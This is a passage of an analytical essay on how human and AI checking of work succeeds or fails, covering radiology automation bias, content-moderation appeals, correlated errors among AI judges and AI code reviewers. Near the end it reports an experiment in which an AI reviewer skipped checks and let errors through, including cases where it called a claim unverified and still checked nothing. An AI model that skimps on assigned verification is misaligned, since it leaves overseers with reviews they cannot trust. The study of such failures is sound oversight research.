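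Feedback can make checking worse. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who were told after every answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare targets than people who got no feedback. When almost every answer is a correct "no", the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Software that tells checkers after each AI draft that they were right to approve it could have the same effect.

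### What happens when the AI is wrong?

AI can find cancers that a tired radiologist would miss, but it can also mislead radiologists through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

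| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong. They had little reason to trust it so much, since an AI that is wrong in a quarter of cases would still get ten in a row right about 6 percent of the time.

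Newer experiments suggest that the harm depends on how people use the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, from 2025, participants gave their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6. If these effects held for any AI, it would need to be right more than 26 percent of the time to improve the average participant's accuracy, and more than 42 percent of the time to improve the average student's. People can be prone to automation bias and still do better with AI than without it. Giving their own answer first may have protected these participants, though the study did not test that.

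Some readers are more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in 2026, compared second readers' decisions after a first reading by an AI with their decisions after one by a person. The odds that second readers would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But the AI also raised more false alarms, so final decisions were correct 80.8 percent of the time when the AI read first and 85.0 percent when a person did.

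AI errors are much more common in these experiments than in most clinics. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, chose 20 brain scans so that the AI had made at least one false finding in half of them. Such experiments can show what people do with a wrong suggestion, but not how well they would catch one after months of right ones, when the low-prevalence effect would add to automation bias.

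### Combining two opinions

Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the chance of various problems from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates beside them. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

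Seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They moved their own estimates about 18 percent of the way towards the AI's and took 4 percent longer. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when they were confident that a patient did not have a problem, but reduced it when they were uncertain. Seeing the patient's medical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate.

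Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's estimate less weight than their own, which is the opposite of automation bias, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both estimates came from the same X-ray. For example, suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 50 percent. If the AI's estimate is also 50 percent because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50 percent. Counting the shadow twice would raise the radiologist's estimate to 90 percent.

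Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. Training might change that, but offering some of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy did not seem to. The AI's effect on them was not significantly different from its effect on the others. The bonus was modest, and the experiment did not test whether it helped them find rare problems.

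### Do radiologists defer more over time?

An experiment that lasts a few hours can't show whether people get into the habit of agreeing with an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a US health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, including some from before the AI was introduced. The AI flagged about 11 percent of the scans it processed.

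Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's flags in the first year and 12 percent in the second, after which the share roughly levelled off. They continued to diagnose clots in 2 to 3 percent of the scans the AI had cleared, which suggests that radiologists as a group kept examining those scans themselves. However, the typical radiologist disagreed with the AI less often over time on both flagged and cleared scans.

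Radiologists may have learned that the AI's flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. The same uncertainty exists in code review, where approvals of AI agents' work also rose with experience. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the AI arrived, but they are too crude a measure to detect a small change in missed clots or needless treatments. A better test would be to have independent experts re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's verdict. If radiologists had become careless, they would have accepted a growing share of the flags the experts judged false.

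After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Agreement with the AI was highest among radiologists who opened its preview image moderately often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely opened the preview were bypassing the AI, while those who opened it most often were checking the AI's work.

### Can AI replace the second reader?

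The best evidence on what happens when people do less checking comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

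*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the final results. The table also includes detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
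| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent less reading in the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This implies that about one mammogram in eight still had two readers.

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces them. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they did, because the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 35 percent to a rise of 18 percent. The AI group also had fewer invasive and fewer large interval cancers, but those numbers are small.

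The share of cancers found at screening is also hard to interpret, because it can rise when fewer cancers are missed or when radiologists find cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. The second reason accounts for most of the increase in MASAI, where screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Finding the others early may still have helped, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm.

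Even so, the trial is strong evidence that radiologists can do much less checking without letting many more cancers through, because the AI directed the second reading to where it was most useful, in line with the threshold rule. Suppose six of 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI places five of them among the 120 with the highest risk. If the first reader misses a fifth of cancers and a second would catch half of those, a second reader finds one more cancer for every 240 mammograms in the high-risk group and one for every 8,800 in the other group. At a minute per mammogram, finding one more cancer takes four hours in the high-risk group and 147 hours in the other. Lead author Jessie Gommers said, in comments that AJMC published, that the time saved could let radiologists do other clinical work and might shorten patients' waiting times.

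Sorting may have a drawback because it makes cancer even rarer in the low-risk group. In the example, a radiologist reading that group would see one cancer in 880 mammograms instead of one in 167. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting may unconsciously change how readily radiologists report a cancer. MASAI's results include any such effect, but only during the trial, which enrolled women for 20 months. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun using AI this way, so routine counts of interval cancers could show whether the results last.

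A better AI would not necessarily find more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for the older version. Some of the interval cancers may have been impossible to see on the mammograms.

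Other studies have used AI in place of one of the two readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which replacing one radiologist with AI halved the number of independent readings by radiologists and found about as many cancers. But the AI and the radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists would, so 38 percent more cases needed further discussion. In a study by Marinovich and colleagues, AI replaced half of the initial readings, but total human reading fell by only 41 percent because discussions increased. Some of the checking therefore shifted from routine cases to disputed ones. The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results before giving their own opinions, so they could not copy those results or rely on them.

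### Who is liable for a missed cancer?

Radiologists can be sued over what they miss. This liability increases their own share of the damage, D, so it should make checking more worthwhile. The effect is less simple when an AI has already given an opinion.

A radiologist can dismiss an AI's flag, check it, or accept it without looking closely. Liability for missed disease discourages dismissing the flag, but it doesn't favor checking over accepting, because the disease gets treated either way. The choice between checking and accepting depends on what the radiologist loses if a healthy patient is treated. Suppose one flag in ten is false, a check takes five minutes, and a needless treatment does 500 minutes' worth of harm, of which the radiologist bears only 20. Accepting every flag then loses the radiologist an average of two minutes per flag, less than the five a check takes, but the total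 harm averages 50 minutes per flag. Heavier penalties for needless treatment could make checking the better option for the radiologist.

If courts counted the AI's result in a radiologist's defence, radiologists would have less to lose from missing something on a scan the AI had cleared, and so less reason to search it. Otherwise, they would have as much reason to search as before.

Direct evidence on this is scarce. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that radiologists may have come to reject fewer flags to avoid liability, but they did not test this. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), clinicians discussed an AI that would check the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Some worried that junior colleagues would not feel confident enough to overrule it. They thought full automation would save time in intensive care, but only if the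 AI also took over responsibility for the assessment. A doctor who has to answer for the result has a reason to look at the X-ray too, so the AI saves less time.

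## What does content moderation show?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, adverts and accounts to remove or restrict. On many large social media platforms, automated systems make most of these decisions. People review some of the rest, such as those where the systems' confidence is low. Users can appeal, and someone whose post is wrongly removed can object as soon as they find out, whereas a missed cancer may take years to come to light.

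The European Union's Digital Services Act makes part of this process public. Whenever platforms restrict content, they must give users a reason and file a copy in a public database. As the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains, the largest platforms must also report every six months on their moderation, including the error rates of their automated systems. Users can complain to the platform for free and can take the dispute to an independent body.

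### Who notices a mistake?

A platform can mistakenly remove a harmless post or leave up a harmful one. Someone whose post is wrongly removed gets a notice, knows what the post said and bears much of the damage, so checking the decision takes them little effort and is often worthwhile. Nobody gets a notice when a harmful post stays up. It harms the people it attacks or misleads, and each of the thousands who see it can leave the reporting to someone else, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The platform loses little from most single mistakes of either kind.

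Organisations sometimes volunteer to check platforms' moderation. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews platforms' decisions, describes in its *Transparency Report* (2026) disputes brought by digiQ, a Slovak association. Most concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. The Centre sided with digiQ in 84 percent of the cases where it reviewed the content. These cases show that platforms miss hate speech in Slovak, but they don't show how often, because digiQ chose which posts to contest.

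### How much do machines decide?

Platforms filed 3.8 billion moderation decisions in a recent six-month period, 43 percent of them fully automated, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Maynard points out in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that most of the entries come from Google Shopping, which files one for each product listing it takes down. The 43 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to automation on social media.

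*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million entries from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, although it made nearly all its decisions the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible for human reviewers. Facebook and Instagram marked none, but their owner, Meta, described extensive automation in its separate reports. The Commission met the platforms on 2 December 2026 to discuss such inconsistencies (*Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*).

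The platforms also publish three measures of how well their automated systems work. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags, and accuracy is the share of all items that it classifies correctly. The first three columns of figures below come from Trujillo and colleagues' tables. The last is calculated from those three, assuming that a platform's figures all describe the same set of items.

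| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |

High accuracy means little when few posts break the rules. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break them. A system with Facebook's precision and recall would flag 520 of those posts, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless ones. Its accuracy would be 99.95 percent, but a system that flagged nothing would still be 99.9 percent accurate.

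TikTok's figures seem to come from a very different test, in which nearly every item broke the rules. They imply that its systems misjudged more than half of the few harmless items. TikTok probably measured its systems on content that was already under suspicion, in which case its recall leaves out harmful videos that nobody suspected. YouTube's recall is so low that it may rest on an unusual definition. The table therefore can't show which platform misses the most.

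Even one company's figures can differ. Meta reported precision of 96 and 97 percent in its European reports, but *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals worldwide at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta also calculated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. That can be consistent with the worldwide figures because Meta removed less than 1 percent of posts. Users can judge how far to trust a removal from the share of removals that were correct, but measuring mistakes against all posts makes the problem look a hundred times smaller.

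### What do successful appeals reveal?

In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions over two years and platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

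This doesn't mean that a third of all decisions are wrong, because people are more likely to contest a mistake. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 300 of them wrongly, and users contest 120 of the wrongful removals and 194 of the correct ones. If the platform judges every complaint correctly, it reverses 38 percent of the contested removals, although only 3 percent of all its removals were wrong. If users contested twice as many correct removals, the reversal rate would drop to 24 percent without any change in the number of mistakes.

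Comparing platforms by their reversal rates is risky for the same reason. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 percent of complaints and YouTube in 9.6 percent. But YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded, so it may receive more weak complaints. It may also be more reluctant to admit mistakes.

Reversals are more informative as a share of all decisions. In the example, 120 of 10,000 decisions were reversed, so the true error rate is at least 1.2 percent if the reversals were correct. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions and reported about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative, which gives a minimum error rate of roughly 2.8 percent. Social Media Today reported TikTok's claim that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions were correct, which would mean an error rate of only 2.4 percent. The comparison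 is rough, since some complaints may concern older decisions or kinds of action outside the total.

### Checking by the people harmed

Appeals let a platform find wrongful removals with little reviewing. If reviewing a post takes five minutes, the platform in the example spends 13 minutes per mistake found through appeals, compared with almost three hours if it reviewed removals at random. The people whose posts were removed do the first part of the checking, and their time doesn't appear in the platform's financial accounts.

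But in the example, 180 of the 300 mistakes remain because nobody contests them. A user will complain only if the chance of success, multiplied by what the post is worth to them, exceeds the effort. Losing an account that provides an income easily meets that test, but losing a comment on yesterday's football match may not. A platform can also reduce complaints by making the process harder. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging decisions don't comply with the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

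A platform that judges its AI by appeals alone would then notice fewer of the AI's mistakes. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) called the outcomes of users' appeals the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked. By that measure, a wrongful removal that the user doesn't appeal counts as a success, and harmful videos that the system never removed don't count.

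### Who pays for an outside opinion?

Under Article 21 of the Act, users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, charges users nothing. When the Centre published its first figures, RTÉ (2025) reported that the Centre's future funding would come from fees that social media companies pay for each case. A user who suspects an error can therefore have the decision checked at the expense of the company that may have made the error.

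The Centre received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to its first *Transparency Report* (2025). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000, about half of which were within its remit. It made roughly 10,300 decisions in that second period, and 88 percent of them favoured the user.

That figure exaggerates how often platforms were wrong. In 72 percent of its decisions, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Where the Centre could review the content, it overturned 59 percent of the platforms' decisions, and the rate varied widely by type of dispute.

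| What the user challenged | Cases in which the Centre reviewed the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the user's content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Harmful content left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Maynard found that Article 21 bodies as a whole decided 85.5 percent of disputes against platforms, while platforms reversed their own decisions in 39.1 percent of complaints. He suggests that stronger cases may reach the outside bodies, or that platforms may judge themselves too kindly. Defaults may also explain part of the gap. If other bodies issue as many defaults as the Centre, much of the gap is unrelated to the quality of the original decisions.

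The fees probably do little to make platforms more careful, because disputes are rare. Users filed 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. If each dispute cost a platform €100, it would pay an average of less than six cents per rejected complaint. A platform could save more by keeping users unaware of the dispute bodies than by reviewing complaints better. The Centre reports that platforms have made no progress in telling users about the bodies.

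The decisions are also not binding. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two other organisations. Most favoured the organisations, but the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. A platform that ignores a decision has paid for the check without repairing the harm it caused. In some account disputes, platforms told the Centre that they couldn't locate the content, and in others they argued that Article 21 doesn't cover repeated violations, which the Centre disputes.

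### What happens when platforms cut human review?

TikTok has moved furthest towards automation. In the first half of 2024, it removed 80 percent of rule-breaking videos automatically, according to Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024). In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1 percent of them without human review. Over roughly the same period, its number of EU moderators fell 41 percent, from 6,354 to 3,738, Social Media Today reported.

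Some of the apparent rise in automation may come from a change in what TikTok counts. Its totals have included comments since the second half of 2025, as Mobile Marketing Reads notes in *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Removals rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to 112 million in the second.

TikTok's reported accuracy rates don't show whether moderation quality fell. *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2 percent for TikTok's moderation systems in the first half of 2025. The later figure of 97.6 percent covers only automated decisions, so the two don't establish a decline. TikTok would have had reason to cut human review if its AI had improved or if other people bore most of the damage from mistakes. The law leaves that choice to the company. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025), Virkkunen wrote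 in January 2025 that the EU's Digital Services Act allows automated moderation and sets no specific rules on resources, though platforms must enforce their rules diligently.

Meta began by changing what its automated systems did. In January 2025, it announced steps to allow more speech and reduce mistakes, including ending its third-party fact-checking programme. It later reported fewer enforcement mistakes in the US and linked the drop to more targeted automation. Worldwide, Meta still wrongly removed more than 50 million items in the third quarter of 2025, based on the figures in Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

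Removing less could leave more harmful content up. Meta tracks this through prevalence, an estimate of how common rule-breaking content is, and reported that it stayed steady in most categories. In the third quarter, the estimates rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. That may be true, but the labelling changed at the same time as enforcement, so their effects on the trend can't be separated.

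Automation also allows a single software fault to affect a whole platform at once, whereas a careless moderator affects only the posts that person reviews. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. Meta also plans to use AI to measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same content as the AI that removes posts, the statistics will omit that content too.

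Meta has since cut human review as well. Its EU moderators fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between March and August 2026, according to Shopifreaks (2026), a trade newsletter. User reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while every major category of report on Facebook fell by more than 10 percent. The two platforms share moderators, so the staff cuts alone are unlikely to explain both trends. Growth in Instagram's user base could explain some of the difference.

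### Seeing the AI's verdict first

When an AI flags a post as suspicious and sends it to a moderator, the moderator knows before reading it that the AI has flagged it. Automation bias, which misled even experienced radiologists, could be stronger in moderators, who have less time per item and apply vaguer rules. But they may also see the AI make obvious mistakes every day, such as flagging a joke as a threat, and learn to distrust it.

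The same bias could distort a platform's published error rate if reviewers know the AI's verdict when they check its decisions. Suppose 8 percent of automated removals are wrong and reviewers accept 70 percent of those. The platform would then report an error rate of 2.4 percent. It could measure the bias by giving moderators a random mix of removed and untouched posts, showing the AI's verdict on half of them and hiding it on the rest. Including untouched posts would also reveal harmful content that neither the AI nor any user had reported. However, moderators would have to read many harmless posts to find it, and people tend to miss harmful posts when they are rare.

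## Can AI checkers raise the level of scrutiny?

An AI can check another AI's work for much less than a person can. In Lijo's experiment, AI models drafted and checked one-page financial briefs in 540 sessions, which would have cost $9.27 at list prices, or under two cents each. If the checking cost, k, falls by 99 percent, so does the break-even error rate, k/D. For the team that would lose ten hours to each uncaught error, the rate drops from 0.83 percent to 0.0083 percent, so even an AI that makes an error in one of every 10,000 briefs would be worth checking.

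Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that several AI models have verified, such as accurate facts and a consistent argument. He adds that AI models may turn out to be better at refereeing than at writing. Unknown writers would then benefit, because readers could test their work instead of relying on reputation.

More checking leads to far fewer escaped errors only if the AI checker catches most of what the first AI gets wrong.

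### When the checker has the same blind spots

Suppose an AI errs in 1 percent of outputs and a second AI checks them all. If the checker catches 90 percent of the errors, 0.1 percent of outputs still contain an error. If it catches only 40 percent because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first AI, 0.6 percent still contain one. Errors that two systems share are called correlated errors.

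Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of ordinary errors but none in the shared blind spot, which contains five-ninths of all errors. It then catches 40 percent of all errors. A second checker with the same blind spot lowers the escaped-error rate from 0.6 to 0.56 percent, and further checkers cannot bring it below 0.556 percent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a limit of this kind, which arises because later checks are likely to miss the same errors as the first ones. The paper cites tests of 14 openly available models, in which 64.5 percent of a model's own errors survived its self-check on average, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

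Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking can therefore create false confidence. A firm that replaces expensive human checks with cheap AI ones can report that it verifies more of its output, but the share it verifies is the same whether 0.1 or 0.6 percent of outputs get through with an error. The warning comes from a theoretical model, and how strongly it applies depends on how often AI systems make the same mistakes.

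### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A checker that answers the question itself and compares the results would approve an error whenever it chose the same wrong answer.

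Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. If two judges each err 8 percent of the time, that correlation implies that the second judge would repeat about 60 percent of the first judge's errors and catch about 40 percent, as in the example above.

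A majority vote among the three judges was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely better than a single judge. Three independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation. Here the three judges provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items.

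Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since judges who all answer correctly are then marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten less accurate judges, but a few wrong labels matter more when judges err only 8 percent of the time.

As AI improves, fewer errors can get past an AI checker even if the two models become more similar. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes errors specific to one model faster than shared ones. Suppose an AI errs in 10 percent of outputs, and the checker misses the fifth of those errors that fall in a shared blind spot but catches 90 percent of the rest. Then 2.8 percent of outputs get through with an error. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 percent but three-fifths of its errors are now shared,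 0.64 percent get through. The share of errors the checker catches has halved, from 72 to 36 percent, but the share of outputs with an uncaught error has fallen by more than three-quarters.

### Does it help to use a different model?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and measured how much accuracy would improve if a system kept generating answers until a checker accepted one. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model of a different family. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks.

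Self-checks may add little partly because some models already check their work while producing it. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96 percent of answers from one recent model family, but in only 1 to 2 percent from two older ones. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests the same explanation for why one coding model benefited from reviewing its own draft and another did not.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one AI model had written. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, caught 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company caught 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different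 models. The planted errors may also differ from those the original model tends to make, so the experiment may leave out the errors it is least able to catch.

Models can sometimes detect their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 pieces of their own code that contained proven security flaws. When asked to look for flaws, the models identified 78.7 percent of the pieces as vulnerable. The test included only flawed code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100 percent. Still, the result suggests that a model may make a type of mistake that it can detect when asked.

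### When an AI summarises and referees research

The evidence a checker uses can also contain correlated errors. Kuhle models readers who have too little time to check papers and instead ask an AI what the literature concludes. Each question has two possible answers, and the AI reports the one that most papers support. Careful authors reach the right answer independently with probability a, which is above one half. The other authors all copy the answer of a single AI.

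Suppose careful papers are right 80 percent of the time and the AI's answer is wrong. If 30 of 100 papers copy the AI, 56 of the 70 careful papers are right, which is a majority of all 100, so the summary is right. If 40 papers copy it, only 48 are right, and the summary is wrong. In a large literature where careful papers are right with probability a, the threshold is reached when a share 1 − 1/(2a) of papers copy the AI, or 37.5 percent here. The summary is always right below that threshold, which makes it more reliable than any single paper, but above it the summary is wrong whenever the AI is. If the AI errs on 10 percent of questions, crossing the threshold raises the summary's error rate from zero to 10 percent.

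The tipping point is lower if an AI also referees the papers. Suppose the referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but only a share r of those that disagree. The formula becomes 1 − 1/(a(1 + r)). If the referee accepts half of the papers that disagree, the tipping point falls from 37.5 to 16.7 percent. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the AI's mistakes prevail even when nobody copies its answers, because out of 100 careful papers the referee accepts all 20 that are wrong and fewer than 20 of the 80 that are right.

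Kuhle proposes that summaries draw on papers no referee has filtered, which brings the tipping point back to 37.5 percent. Giving less weight to papers that copy the AI would also help, if the summariser could identify them. He assumes a pessimistic case, in which the referee is no more likely to accept a dissenting paper that is right than one that is wrong. A referee that could judge the evidence would do less harm.

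### AI reviewers that don't look

An AI checker can also miss errors because it doesn't look for them. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up any of them in the companies' official filings. Its prompt told it to assume that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore save time on average if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error.

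Lijo told the model the true error rate in 120 reviews, and in 96 percent of them the model looked up either every figure or none. When the rate was 2 percent, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5 percent, it looked up every figure in about half of them, and at 10 percent or more, it did so in all of them. The model could have done better at the lowest rate by checking part of a brief, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

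In the comparison mentioned earlier, Lijo used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent. When the model was told that rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was 3 percent, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. By the time values given in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage.

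The model could find these errors, and it corrected a wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed one. But it had good reason not to look, because the 3 percent rate claimed for the drafter is below the prompt's break-even rate. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model described the 3 percent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

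The experiment covers one model, one kind of brief and planted errors, and its prompt specified how much time to count for each lookup, so it doesn't show how AI reviewers behave without such instructions. It does suggest that people who set up an AI checker should not make it limit its checks as if each took as long as it takes a person. An AI lookup takes far less than three minutes of anyone's time. If the prompt had counted three seconds per lookup instead, checking everything would have been worthwhile at any error rate above 0.075 percent, and a reviewer that followed the same arithmetic would have checked every brief even when told the error rate was 3 percent.

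### AI reviewers in software projects

Many software projects use AI agents to review pull requests. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that developers merged 45.2 percent of the requests reviewed only by AI agents, compared with 68.4 percent of those reviewed only by people. They also examined 98 requests that only agents had reviewed and developers had closed without merging. In 60 percent of these, less than about a third of the agents' comments concerned important problems.

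The lower merge rate doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse at finding errors, because a strict checker would also lead developers to merge less code, and people may ignore requests they don't want anyway. Irrelevant comments are a clearer problem because somebody has to read them. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 drafts, ten of which are wrong, and catches nine but also flags 5 percent of the correct ones. A person then has to examine about 59 drafts to find nine errors. At five minutes each, this takes just under five hours, compared with 83 hours to check every draft. But about five out of six flags are false, so people may learn to dismiss them.

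AI reviewers can make their flags easier to check by providing evidence. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models rejected proposed code changes in 232 reviews and demonstrated the fault in 216 of them, for example with an input and the output it produced. A developer can confirm such a fault without working out what the reviewer meant.

How often developers act on AI comments varies widely. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a study in which developers addressed 60 percent of human comments but between 0.9 and 19.2 percent of comments from AI agents. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites the company Beko, which reported resolving 73.8 percent of automated comments, but cautions that closing a discussion is different from repairing the fault.

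AI review may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer after its release in 2025. Reviews of human submissions became faster, but developers submitted more requests at first, and project maintainers had more to review. Human submissions later declined, while those from bots, mostly simple programs that make routine changes, stayed high and took longer to merge. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

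### Proofs that a computer can check

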